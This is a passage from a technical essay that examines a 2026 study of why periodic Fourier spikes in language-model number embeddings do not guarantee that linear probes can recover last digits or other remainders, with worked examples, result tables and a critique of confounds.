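# Fourier spikes without usable linear probes: why periodic structure in a trained sequence model may not be decodable

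## Number embeddings, Fourier spectra and linear probes

A language model represents every word or number it reads as a vector, a list of about a thousand coordinates learned in training. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same ten billion tokens of web text. When the vectors for 0 to 999 are placed in numerical order, a pattern that repeats every ten numbers is stronger in the LSTM's vectors than in the Transformer's. Yet a simple classifier can recover a number's last digit about 87% of the time from the Transformer's vectors, and only at chance from the LSTM's. This mismatch is unexpected because numbers ten apart share a last digit.

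### Tokens, embeddings and residue classes

A tokenizer first cuts a language model's input text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and strings of digits. Every token has an embedding, a row of d numbers in a table, and the network's calculations start from these rows. Training adjusts the table along with the rest of the network. In the Transformer that Fu and colleagues trained, d is 1,024 and the table holds 131 million numbers, enough for roughly 128,000 tokens. That model also uses the table at its output, where it compares its final vector with every row to score candidates for the next token. The number embedding e(n) is the row for the token that represents the integer n.

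Whether an integer has its own row in the embedding matrix depends on the tokenizer. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text. *Can LLMs predict the convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (2024) points out that, without special rules for numbers, this procedure gives single tokens only to the three-digit numbers that are frequent in the text. GPT-2, for instance, has single tokens for only 819 of the integers below 1,000.

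The tokenizer for Meta's Llama-3 models uses a hard-coded search pattern to split text into chunks, then merges only within each chunk. In PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer*, a public implementation, the digit part of the pattern matches runs of one to three digits, so no token can span more than three. The vocabulary contains every integer from 0 to 999. Longer numbers are split from the left, as *Number Cookbook* (2024) describes, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. Other model families split numbers into single digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counts one token for 100 in Llama-3 and three in Gemma and Qwen, so those two families have no single embedding for 100 to examine. Fu and colleagues use the Llama-3 tokenizer for the models they train on text, which gives them N = 1,000 number embeddings with no gaps.

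A residue class mod T is the set of all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T, and n mod T is the remainder for a number n. For T = 2 the classes are the even and the odd numbers, 500 of each. For T = 10 there are ten classes of 100 numbers, one for each last digit.

### The Fourier spectrum of a list of vectors

The discrete Fourier transform measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each of a set of frequencies. Here the sequence is e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on up to e(999). The numerical order is the researcher's choice, since a token's position in the table has no bearing on what the network does with it. At frequency ν, which can be any multiple of 1/N from 0 up to (N − 1)/N, the transform is

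$$F_\nu = N^{-1/2} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \exp(-2\pi i \nu n)\; e(n).$$

Here e(n) is the embedding, and the exponential factor is a complex number that sits on the unit circle and makes a fraction ν of a full turn each time n goes up by one. If the entries of the sequence rise and fall in time with that rotation, the terms pile up. If they do not, the terms point in all directions and mostly cancel. Because e(n) has d coordinates, F_ν has d coordinates too, and the power at frequency ν is the sum of their squared magnitudes:

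$$\|F_\nu\|^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \big|F_\nu^{(j)}\big|^2.$$

The sequence of single numbers 3, 1, 3, 1 has period 2 and is short enough to transform by hand. With N = 4, the available frequencies are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the factor in front of the sum is 1/2. At frequency 1/2, the rotating factor alternates between 1 and −1, so the sum is 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4. Half of that is 2, and the power is 4. At frequency 1/4, the factor runs through 1, −i, −1 and i, so the two 3s cancel, the two 1s cancel, and the power is 0. The power at frequency 0 depends only on the average of the sequence. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, which never repeats, is a useful comparison.

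| Frequency | Period | Power for 3, 1, 3, 1 | Power for 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (average level) | 16 | 25 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3/4 | mirror image of 1/4 | 0 | 2 |

Apart from its average, the repeating sequence has all its power at frequency 1/2. The climbing sequence has power at both the slow and fast frequencies, with more at the slow one. In each column, the powers add up to the sum of the squared entries (20 and 30), so the transform redistributes the sequence's total power without changing it.

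If the repeating sequence has a second coordinate, so that its entries are (3, 0), (1, 2), (3, 0), (1, 2), then at frequency 1/2 the first coordinate of F is 2 and the second is −2. The power is 4 + 4 = 8. How much each coordinate contributed can't be determined from this total alone.

A Fourier spike at period T is a peak in power at frequency 1/T relative to the surrounding frequencies. For the thousand number embeddings, periods 10, 5 and 2 correspond to frequencies 100/1000, 200/1000 and 500/1000, which lie exactly on the grid of available frequencies because 10, 5 and 2 divide 1,000. Since 3 does not divide 1,000, the frequency for period 3 falls between two grid points. Fu and colleagues divide each plotted spectrum by its median, so a spike's height is a multiple of the median for that model, and heights in different plots cannot be used to compare raw power.

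A pattern can also repeat every ten numbers without being a smooth wave. Such a pattern may have power at frequencies 2/10, 3/10 and so on up to 9/10 as well as at 1/10, so a spike at period 5 (frequency 2/10) or period 2 (frequency 5/10) can belong to a period-10 pattern. The harmonic power Φ_T is the sum of the power at all these frequencies.

### Linear probes, held-out numbers and Cohen's κ

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's stored vectors without changing the model. Fu and colleagues use logistic regression with T classes. For each class c, the probe computes the score w_c · e(n) + b_c, where w_c is a weight vector and b_c is a constant, and it picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct class tends to score highest. The probe is called linear because the boundaries between classes are flat (lines in two dimensions,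 planes in three).

A probe's accuracy on the numbers it was trained on means very little. For T = 10 and d = 1,024, the probe has 10,250 adjustable values and at most a thousand examples to fit. Barring coincidences, flat boundaries can perfectly separate 900 vectors in 1,024 dimensions under any labelling, including a random one. A probe could therefore get every training number right on embeddings that contain no trace of the last digit. The informative test uses numbers held out of training, for example by checking whether a probe trained on 7, 17 and 37 but not on 27 classifies 27 as ending in 7.

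In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the thousand numbers into ten parts of 100, trains a probe on nine parts and scores it on the tenth, then repeats the procedure until each part has served once as the test set. Fu and colleagues do this with three random seeds and average the 30 results. Residue classes count as separable when a probe predicts them well for held-out numbers. The last-digit classes are separable by this standard in the Transformer but not in the LSTM.

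Raw accuracy is awkward to compare across moduli. An accuracy of 50% is worthless at T = 2, where a coin does as well, and at T = 10 it is five times the chance rate. Cohen's κ removes the difference by rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100%. For classes of equal size the formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{T} + \kappa\left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right).$$

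The Transformer trained on ordinary text with the Muon optimizer reaches κ = 85.4% at T = 10, which is an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.854 = 86.9%. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each training sequence with numbers from other documents, κ fell to 28.8%, an accuracy of 35.9%. That accuracy is poor but still more than three times the chance rate, while the LSTM's is at chance. The same κ corresponds to a different accuracy at each modulus. At T = 2, a κ of 85.4% would mean an accuracy of 92.7%. κ is negative when a probe does worse than guessing. The lowest value that Fu and colleagues report for a pretrained model's number embeddings is −12.8%, for GPT-2 XL at T = 7.

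### The kinds of model under comparison

The systems in these comparisons differ a good deal in how they arrive at a vector for a number.

- A Transformer passes a text through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every token's vector draw directly on the vectors of the tokens before it.
- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) takes one token at a time and carries everything from earlier in the text in a state of fixed size, which it updates at each step through nonlinear gates.
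- A linear recurrent network also carries a fixed-size state, but the new state is a linear function of the old one. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are two recent designs of this kind, with different rules for the update.
- word2vec produces one vector per word by training a very small network to predict words from their neighbours, or the neighbours from the word.
- PPMI (positive pointwise mutual information) needs no neural network. It is a table of how much more often two words occur near each other than their separate frequencies would predict, on a logarithmic scale and with zeros in place of negative entries.

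The Transformer, the LSTM and the linear recurrent networks all learn their embeddings by predicting the next token, while word2vec and PPMI use only word co-occurrence.

### How a spike came to mean learned structure

A spike and a successful probe do go together when numbers are arranged on a circle, which explains why people equated the two. If each number n is placed at an angle of 36n degrees, with coordinates cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10), all numbers with the same last digit land on the same point, and the spectrum has all its power at frequency 1/10 and its mirror image 9/10. A linear probe can then identify the last digit perfectly by scoring each digit by the dot product between the number's position and that digit's point. This product is 1 for the correct digit and at most 0.81 (the cosine of 36 degrees) for any other. If number embeddings consisted only of such circles, the spectrum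 would be enough to show whether a linear probe could succeed.

Researchers first found such circles in networks trained only on modular arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder on division by 113. The Fourier transform of its embedding table had appreciable size at only six frequencies, five of which the later parts of the network used to add by rotation. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, applied the same kind of transform to GPT-2 XL, which had learned from ordinary text. Its embeddings of 0 to 520 had outlying components at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and other pretrained models looked similar. They interpreted the short periods as the way a model works out whether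 a sum is even or what its last digit is. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, assumed that language models learn such features and built number embeddings directly out of circles with periods 10, 100 and so on. By then, spikes in the Fourier spectrum were taken as a sign of learned modular structure. Fu and colleagues, a group that includes everyone who wrote the 2024 paper, now call that inference unreliable and cite both the 2023 and the 2024 work as instances of it. This is somewhat unfair to Nanda and colleagues, who called the periodicity "suggestive evidence" and then deleted frequencies from the network's output to see which ones it needed. Zhou and colleagues also ran deletion experiments, on the outputs of a model's layers, but for the embeddings of most of their pretrained models they relied on the spectrum. Neither group tested whether embeddings with the same spikes could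 differ in what a linear probe recovers from them.

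## The training runs in which spikes and probe accuracy differ

Fu and colleagues trained their own models from random starting weights so they could vary the architecture, the optimizer or the text while holding the rest fixed. They aimed for 300 million parameters per model and trained each one on a single pass through about 9.4 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. All four neural architectures (Transformer, Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and LSTM) use the Llama-3 tokenizer, a width of 1,024 and tied embeddings (one table for both input and output). Training therefore adjusts a number's row in the table both when the number appears in the context and when the model has to predict it.

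### Architectures and optimizers

An optimizer uses the model's errors to update its weights. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, sets a separate step size for each weight from a running record of that weight's gradients. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the size of the update across directions. Fu and colleagues trained the Transformer and the two linear recurrent networks with each optimizer, but the LSTM only with AdamW. They also built word2vec and PPMI vectors from the same text.

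| System | Optimizer | κ at T = 10 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Muon | 85.4 | 86.9 |
| Transformer | AdamW | 72.1 | 74.9 |
| Mamba-2 | AdamW | 80.1 | 82.1 |
| Mamba-2 | Muon | 76.7 | 79.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Muon | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | AdamW | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| word2vec | – | 29.3 | 36.4 |
| PPMI | – | 27.1 | 34.4 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | AdamW | about 2 | about 12 |

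Every system in the table has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The spectra of the Transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are nearly identical under both optimizers. The LSTM has the most prominent spikes but the lowest probe accuracy. Its harmonic power at period 10 is about ten times the Transformer's (337 against 34, as printed beside the spectra in Fu et al.).

A probe on the PPMI table gets a third of the last digits right, so the training text contains information about last digits that simple counting can extract but that a linear probe can't recover from the LSTM's embeddings. The word2vec and PPMI scores also show that separability comes in degrees, since both fall within the wide gap between the LSTM's score and the Transformer's.

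In the Muon runs, Muon trains only the weight matrices inside the network, and AdamW trains the embedding table with the same learning rate as in the AdamW runs. The Transformer's 13-point difference in κ must therefore come mostly from the gradients that reach the table from the rest of the network. Muon has no general advantage, since Mamba-2 scores slightly higher with AdamW. That 3-point difference is small enough to ignore, because an accuracy near 80% on a thousand numbers has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

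Fu and colleagues also tracked the Transformer during training. Harmonic power and probe accuracy at periods 2, 5 and 10 both rose smoothly from the start, without the sudden jump that Nanda and colleagues saw in modular addition. A researcher who studied only this model would have good reason to treat the spike as a proxy for separability.

### Remainders other than the last digit

The last digit is one of nine properties that Fu and colleagues probed for. These are their κ scores, in per cent, for each modulus from 2 to 10:

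| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Muon) | 96 | −4 | 35 | 64 | 11 | −9 | 10 | −5 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | −5 | 37 | 55 | 11 | −7 | 14 | −5 | 78 |
| LSTM | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Fu and colleagues describe the LSTM as near chance at every modulus, which is fair, though its score at T = 2 may not be pure noise. A κ of 9 corresponds to an accuracy of 54.5%, nearly three standard errors above chance for a thousand numbers. The LSTM's vectors may weakly encode whether a number is odd or even.

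They also call the Transformer's result at T = 4 nontrivial. It is above chance, but parity (whether a number is odd or even) would be enough to produce it. A probe that detects only parity can rule out two of the four remainders and guess between the other two. It is right half the time, which gives κ = (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 33%. The Transformer scores 35% and Gated DeltaNet 37%. Parity alone gives 20% at T = 6 and 14% at T = 8, and neither model exceeds those values. So there is little sign that these two models encode anything about remainders mod 4, 6 or 8 beyond parity.

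A number's last digit determines its remainder mod 5, and the ten-class probe identifies the Transformer's last digits correctly 87% of the time. Yet in the T = 5 column, the five-class probe has a κ of only 64, or an accuracy of 71%. The information is present, so the shortfall must come from the probe. A five-class linear probe must score numbers ending in 2 and numbers ending in 7 as one class, so any difference between them adds unwanted variation within that class. Running the ten-class probe and then merging its answers in pairs avoids this, but the combined procedure is no longer linear.

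Some scores are below chance, such as the Transformer's κ of −9 at T = 7, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 7%, half of what guessing would give. A probe can be wrong that consistently only if something biases it towards wrong answers. One likely cause is that numbers with similar spellings and uses have similar vectors. The training numbers most similar to 27 might be 17, 37, 26, 28 and 127, and none of them has the same remainder as 27 when divided by 3, 7 or 9. A probe that generalises from these numbers to 27 will tend to predict one of their remainders. On this reading, a negative κ is a by-product of the similarity between these vectors and is not evidence of modular structure.

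### What the altered training texts remove

If the spectra barely differ while probe accuracy varies so widely, something other than the source of the spikes must make the classes separable. To find it, Fu and colleagues retrained the Muon Transformer under altered conditions, each meant to remove one kind of information about numbers.

Swap Numbers keeps every word in place and replaces the number tokens with a consecutive run of number tokens from elsewhere in the corpus. For example, the Llama-3 tokenizer splits the year 1994 into 199 and 4. If those tokens replace the numbers in "Bake at 350 degrees for 45 minutes", the text becomes "Bake at 199 degrees for 4 minutes". The numbers still follow one another in a natural order, but they are no longer related to the words around them.

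The context-length runs keep the text unchanged but split each sequence into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens, which the model processes as if they were separate documents. In a two-token window, the 350 in "at 350 degrees" appears with either "at" or "degrees", but not both.

Isolate-k also leaves the text unchanged. It divides each sequence into segments with at most k number tokens and restricts attention so that each token can attend only to tokens in its own segment. The boundaries fall midway through the text between groups of numbers. With k = 1, the example splits between "degrees" and "for", so 350 shares a segment with the words on either side of it but not with 45. Fu and colleagues also restart the position count at every boundary and drop predictions that cross one, so that no information leaks between segments.

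| Condition | κ at T = 10 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 | 86.9 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 74.8 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 | 57.7 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 | 56.5 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.3 | 52.6 |
| 1 number per segment | 45.0 | 50.5 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| Swap Numbers | 28.8 | 35.9 |

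The spectra hardly change across these conditions, and all of them have spikes at 2, 5 and 10. Another run replaces every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies of the numbers. The spikes remain, but probe accuracy falls to chance.

The most informative comparison is between Swap Numbers and one number per segment, because they remove opposite things. Swap Numbers keeps natural sequences of numbers but puts them among the wrong words, and κ is 28.8. With one number per segment, the model sees each number in its original context but sees no other numbers, and κ is 45.0. Either kind of evidence alone gives a partial result, and the Transformer needs both to reach 85.4. The surrounding words seem to contribute more on their own, and they account for most of the result for odd and even, since κ at T = 2 is 85.9 with one number per segment.

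With windows of two, the model sees only one neighbouring token and can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, yet it still beats PPMI and word2vec. Fu and colleagues make a similar point about the run with one number per segment, and conclude that next-token training extracts more modular structure from co-occurrence than the older methods do. That conclusion seems right for these vectors, but the paper does not identify the phrases responsible. The experiments therefore show that ordinary wording carries information about last digits, but not what that information is.

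Their account of three complementary signals (the words around a number, the other numbers nearby and the length of the context) is harder to support in detail, because the alterations overlap. A short window usually contains few numbers, and a segment limited to one number is short wherever numbers are dense, as in a table. Short windows also reduce the amount of training. If the model predicts only within a window, a sequence of 1,024 tokens supplies 1,023 predictions when whole but 512 when cut into pairs. Swap Numbers and Isolate-k can also both split long numbers. In the baking example, the two parts of 1994, 199 and 4, ended up in different places in the sentence. With one number per segment, those parts could never interact. Some of the fall in κ may come from these side effects, but they don't undermine the broader finding, because the spikes survived all of the alterations and the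 probe scores did not.

### Released models

The gap between spikes and probe accuracy is absent from the well-known language models that Fu and colleagues probed. They tested eight, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. At moduli 2, 5 and 10, the lowest κ among them is 98.4, for GPT-2 XL at T = 5, and most scores are above 99. The other moduli vary a great deal:

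| Model | Parameters | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | −3.5 | 64.5 | 9.6 | −9.4 | 36.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3B | 34.3 | 95.7 | 35.2 | −7.1 | 29.9 | −2.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | −10.4 | 77.6 | 4.0 | −12.8 | 32.0 | −8.7 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.4 | 96.8 | 99.3 | 5.7 | 49.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 73.7 | 98.8 | 60.6 | −10.1 | 53.6 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 48.5 | 84.0 | 53.4 | −8.1 | 41.4 | 3.3 |
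| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 99.8 | 82.0 | 97.4 | −10.2 | 54.5 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 98.8 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 84.4 | 95.4 | 92.0 |

Remainders mod 3 become decodable in some of the larger models. Among the three Llama models, which share a tokenizer, κ at T = 3 rises from 34 to 74 to nearly 100 as size increases. But larger models do not always score higher. Mamba-2.8B scores twice as high as Falcon-Mamba-7B, and GPT-2 XL does no better than a GPT-2 one-twelfth its size. At T = 7, increasing the size of the Llama models from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters makes no difference, and only DeepSeek-V3 does well. DeepSeek-V3 is also the only one of the eight models with a high score at T = 9. No other model in the set is of comparable size, so its results could reflect its data or design as much as its scale.

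Unlike the 300-million-parameter models, these models encode more than parity at T = 4. At T = 8, most of them encode roughly as much as a number's remainder mod 4. A model that encoded that remainder perfectly, and nothing more, would reach a κ of 43 at T = 8, and all the models except DeepSeek-V3 score between 30 and 55.

GPT-2 is smaller than the Transformer that Fu and colleagues trained, yet it scores 99.9 at T = 10, compared with 85.4 for the Transformer. Parameter count can't explain this gap, so some other difference in training must. The test sets also differ slightly, because the GPT-2 probe covers only the 819 numbers that are single tokens in GPT-2. The numbers it leaves out are mostly rare, and their embeddings would have had the least training.

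The table can show only a limited amount about the gap between spikes and probe accuracy because it covers only Transformers and two Mamba-type models, the kinds of system that also succeeded in the controlled runs. Fu and colleagues found the usual spikes in the spectra of several other released systems, including xLSTM-7B, a modern relative of the LSTM, and the word vectors GloVe and FastText. A gap would be most likely in these released systems, but the table has no probe scores for them.

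Fu and colleagues also tested seven of the eight models on numbers up to 999,999, which span two or three tokens. They probed the vector for a number's last token at a middle layer, by which point it can include information from the earlier tokens. For moduli 2, 5, 10 and 100, κ is between 96 and 100 in every model. At T = 1,000 it ranges from 88.4 for Llama-3.2-1B to 99.0 for GPT-2 XL, and at T = 7 it is at chance in every model.

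They present this as a harder test because the last token does not determine the number, but that token often determines the remainder. The Llama-3 tokenizer splits 123456 into 123 and 456, and the second token alone gives the remainder mod 10, mod 100 and mod 1,000. For a five-digit number, the last token has two digits and still gives the remainder mod 10 and mod 100. Nine-tenths of the numbers below a million have six digits. If the test numbers were a uniform sample, a probe using only the last token could reach about 91% at T = 1,000. The three Llama models score 88.4, 92.1 and 92.1, so these scores are weak evidence that the models combine information across tokens. The GPT-2 scores of 98 and 99 are better evidence, since its tokenizer has no fixed rule that puts the last three digits in one token.

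### Confounds and replication

The claim that an architecture can have large spikes without separable classes rests on the LSTM, which differs from the other networks in more than its recurrence. It has 232 million parameters, while the others have 316 to 320 million. The embedding tables are all the same size, so the whole difference is in the rest of the network, which has 101 million parameters in the LSTM and 185 to 189 million in the others. The LSTM has no normalisation layers, which keep the size of a network's internal values steady. It is also the only one of the four trained with dropout, which sets a random tenth of those values to zero at each training step. Finally, it lacks the short convolution that Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 use to mix each token with the ones just before it.

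The optimizer is unlikely to be the cause. The other three architectures reach a κ of 70 to 80 with AdamW, so the lack of a Muon run cannot account for a score near zero. Size is also a weaker candidate than it looks, because a PPMI table does better without a network.

Fu and colleagues go further and rule out capacity altogether, because a 4-layer LSTM has the same spikes and the same chance-level probe scores as the 12-layer one. This doesn't follow, since the 12-layer model is already at chance and a smaller model can't score much worse. Training a larger LSTM would have been the informative test. The 4-layer result does make it less plausible that the failure comes from the difficulty of training a deep stack of LSTM layers.

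Fu and colleagues report that the LSTM's probe accuracy no longer stays at chance when they add residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. This points to a more specific cause of the original failure. If so, recurrence through nonlinear gates is not in itself the obstacle, and the original run shows only that this LSTM, trained on this much text, did not develop separable classes. That run is still enough to show that a spike does not guarantee a successful probe, because the model had large spikes and its probe failed. The confounds matter only for identifying which part of the design caused the failure.

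The averages over 30 probe runs might suggest more repetition than there was, because the three random seeds apply to the probes, which Fu and colleagues fitted repeatedly to the same finished embeddings. They mention repeated training with different seeds only for their addition models, where the outcome changed from seed to seed. The first author, Deqing Fu, has posted model weights on Hugging Face under the name deqing, where the page for *convergent-llama-300M-muon-window-64* places that model in a collection of ten. The paper describes ten data conditions, counting the original text, so there was probably one training run for each.

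The lack of repeated training runs matters most for small differences. Without repeats, nobody can tell whether the gap between Gated DeltaNet's 77.8 and Mamba-2's 76.7 comes from their designs, or whether windows of 8 tokens are worse than segments with two numbers. An unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the LSTM's result, because six runs across three other architectures all landed between 69.7 and 85.4, while LSTMs of two depths both landed near zero.

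No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison as of October 2026. In the nearest separate work, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues found that different families of large language models develop equivalent wave-like structures for numbers, which makes their representations largely interchangeable. This fits the near-perfect scores of the released models, but the study does not test a system that has the spikes and fails the probe.

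Outsiders can check some of the measurements without training a new model. deqing's page for *convergent llama 300M muon isolate* offers snapshots of one Isolate model from 200 million tokens of training up to the end, and fitting new probes to them takes little computing power. They would first need to confirm which experiment the weights belong to, because the page describes a mask under which "numbers cannot attend to context", whereas in the paper's version each number can still attend to the words before it in its segment, and the repository's name marks it as old. Measuring how much the scores depend on the training seed would require new pretraining runs.

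## What a Fourier spike measures and where it comes from

Altering the training text lowered the probe scores, in one case to chance, but left the spikes almost unchanged. This can happen because a spike at period T measures how far apart the averages of the residue classes are, and the frequency with which people write each number is enough to separate those averages.

### Harmonic power as variance between class means

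Suppose T divides N, so that each residue class C_r (the numbers with remainder r) has N/T members. Write μ_r for the average embedding in class r and μ for the average over all N numbers. Let δ_r = μ_r − μ be the offset of a class mean from the overall mean, and let ε_n be the difference between e(n) and the mean of its own class. Two d × d matrices then describe how the embeddings spread out:

$$S_B = \frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\delta_r\,\delta_r^\top, \qquad S_W = \frac1N\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\varepsilon_n\,\varepsilon_n^\top.$$

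The between-class scatter S_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The within-class scatter S_W is the covariance of the embeddings around their own class means. The trace Tr of either matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which is the total variance over all d coordinates, so Tr(S_B) is the average squared distance between a class mean and the overall mean.

In symbols, the harmonic power is

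$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\|F_{\ell/T}\|^2.$$

Fu and colleagues prove that Tr(S_B) = Φ_T/N. The proof starts from the rotating factor exp(−2πiℓn/T). Raising n by T adds ℓ whole turns and changes nothing, so all members of a class share the same factor. Their embeddings add up to (N/T)μ_r, which gives

$$F_{\ell/T} = \frac{\sqrt N}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \exp(-2\pi i \ell r/T)\,\mu_r.$$

At a harmonic frequency, then, the transform depends only on the class means. The next step is to square this expression and add it up over ℓ = 0, 1, ..., T − 1. The product of the terms for classes r and s carries the factor exp(−2πiℓ(r − s)/T), and over the full range of ℓ these factors sum to T if r = s and to zero otherwise. Only the squares survive:

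$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{T-1}\|F_{\ell/T}\|^2 = \frac{N}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r\|^2.$$

The term for ℓ = 0 equals N‖μ‖². Subtracting it leaves Φ_T on the left, and on the right N times the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is N times a variance:

$$\Phi_T = N\Big(\frac1T\sum_{r}\|\mu_r\|^2-\|\mu\|^2\Big) = N\,\mathrm{Tr}(S_B).$$

The sequence 3, 1, 3, 1 can be used to check the relation between power and Tr(S_B). Its two class means are 3 and 1, each at distance 1 from the overall mean of 2, so Tr(S_B) = 1. The power at frequency 1/2 is 4, which equals N · Tr(S_B), with N = 4. Remark 2 in the paper incorrectly gives the relation as Φ_T = Tr(S_B)/N, which would make the power 1/4. The correct relation is in the appendix (Lemma 4) and on the project page.

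We can use the identity to convert the reported powers into distances. Φ_10 is 337 for the LSTM and 34 for the Transformer, so Tr(S_B) is 0.337 and 0.034. A typical last-digit mean therefore lies √0.337 ≈ 0.58 from the centre in the LSTM and √0.034 ≈ 0.18 in the Transformer. The LSTM's class means are about three times as spread out, but the probe can't separate its classes.

With N = 1,000, the identity is exact for T = 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10. It fails for 3, 6, 7 and 9, where the classes have unequal sizes and the harmonics don't all fall on the frequency grid.

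### Within-class noise as the rest of the spectrum

The argument also works for whole matrices. In place of the squared length ‖F_ν‖², take the d × d matrix F_νF_ν*, whose entry in row i and column j is coordinate i of F_ν times the complex conjugate of coordinate j. The same cancellations give

$$S_B=\frac1N\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}F_{\ell/T}F_{\ell/T}^{*},\qquad S_W=\frac1N\sum_{\nu\notin H_T}F_\nu F_\nu^{*},$$

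where H_T is the set 0, 1/T, ..., (T − 1)/T. The second formula follows from the first because S_B and S_W add up to the total covariance, which is 1/N times the sum over all nonzero frequencies. Fu and colleagues state only the traces of these two formulas.

Every frequency except zero therefore belongs to either the signal or the noise. For T = 10, nine frequencies make up S_B and the other 990 make up S_W. The noise includes any smooth drift as numbers get larger, any irregularity specific to individual numbers, and any pattern with an unrelated period.

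Which frequencies count as signal and which as noise depends on T. For T = 5 the harmonics are 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5, so a spike at frequency 1/2 counts as noise. The difference between odd and even numbers appears at this frequency, so it is part of the unwanted variation that limits the Transformer's five-class probe.

A plotted power spectrum contains only the traces of the matrices F_νF_ν*, so it omits the direction of each F_ν in the embedding space. Two invented sets of four embeddings show how much information this can leave out.

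| n | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |
| 1 | (−1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, −2) | (−3, 0) |

Both sets have powers 0, 8, 4 and 8 at frequencies 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. In the first set, the sign of the first coordinate separates even from odd. In the second, the numbers lie along a line in the order odd, even, odd, even, so no single cut separates even from odd. The only difference is that the second set has its noise in the same direction as its signal. Adding up the non-harmonic powers in a spectrum gives the total amount of noise but not its directions.

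### Three ways to measure a spike

A researcher can report a peak as raw power, as a multiple of the median power, or as a contrast with the frequencies on either side. These measures can give conflicting results, as they do for the one-coordinate embedding e(n) = n for n from 0 to 999.

This embedding has no repeating pattern, but its last-digit means still differ, from 495 for numbers ending in 0 to 504 for numbers ending in 9, and Φ_10 is 8,250. The power at frequency 1/10 is about 2,620, five times the median of roughly 500. But the power falls steadily from about 2,670 at the grid point just below 1/10 to about 2,570 at the one just above, so there is no peak at 1/10. Only comparing the power with that at neighbouring frequencies correctly shows that there is no period of ten. In real embeddings, any drift with a number's size adds power in the same way.

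The identity uses raw power, which depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding quadruples Φ_T but doesn't change whether flat boundaries can separate the classes. Some of the tenfold gap between the LSTM and the Transformer could therefore come from an overall difference in embedding norm.

Dividing by the median removes the scale, and the LSTM's spikes are still the most prominent in the median-normalised plots. But the median also depends on how the noise is spread across frequencies. Suppose 990 units of noise are spread evenly over 990 frequencies, and a harmonic has power 10. Its normalised height is then 10. If half of the noise moves into the ten lowest frequencies, the normalised height roughly doubles, although the signal and the total noise are unchanged.

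Fu and colleagues define a spike by its contrast with neighbouring frequencies, plot it relative to the median, and compare the Transformer with the LSTM by raw Φ_10. They set no minimum height for a peak. The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 are sharp enough that this matters little, but anyone who claims that one system has a "larger" spike needs to specify the measure.

### Round numbers in ordinary text

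Some numbers appear in text far more often than others. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, extracted 1.7 million numbers from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of texts and speech from the late twentieth century. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. Round numbers are more common than their neighbours partly because people use them as approximations, for example writing 100 when the exact number is 103. Small numbers are also much more common than large ones.

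Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, found that size and roundness govern number frequency in Dutch, German and French, as they do in English.

An invented table of counts for the numbers 10 to 29 is enough to show the effect on a spectrum.

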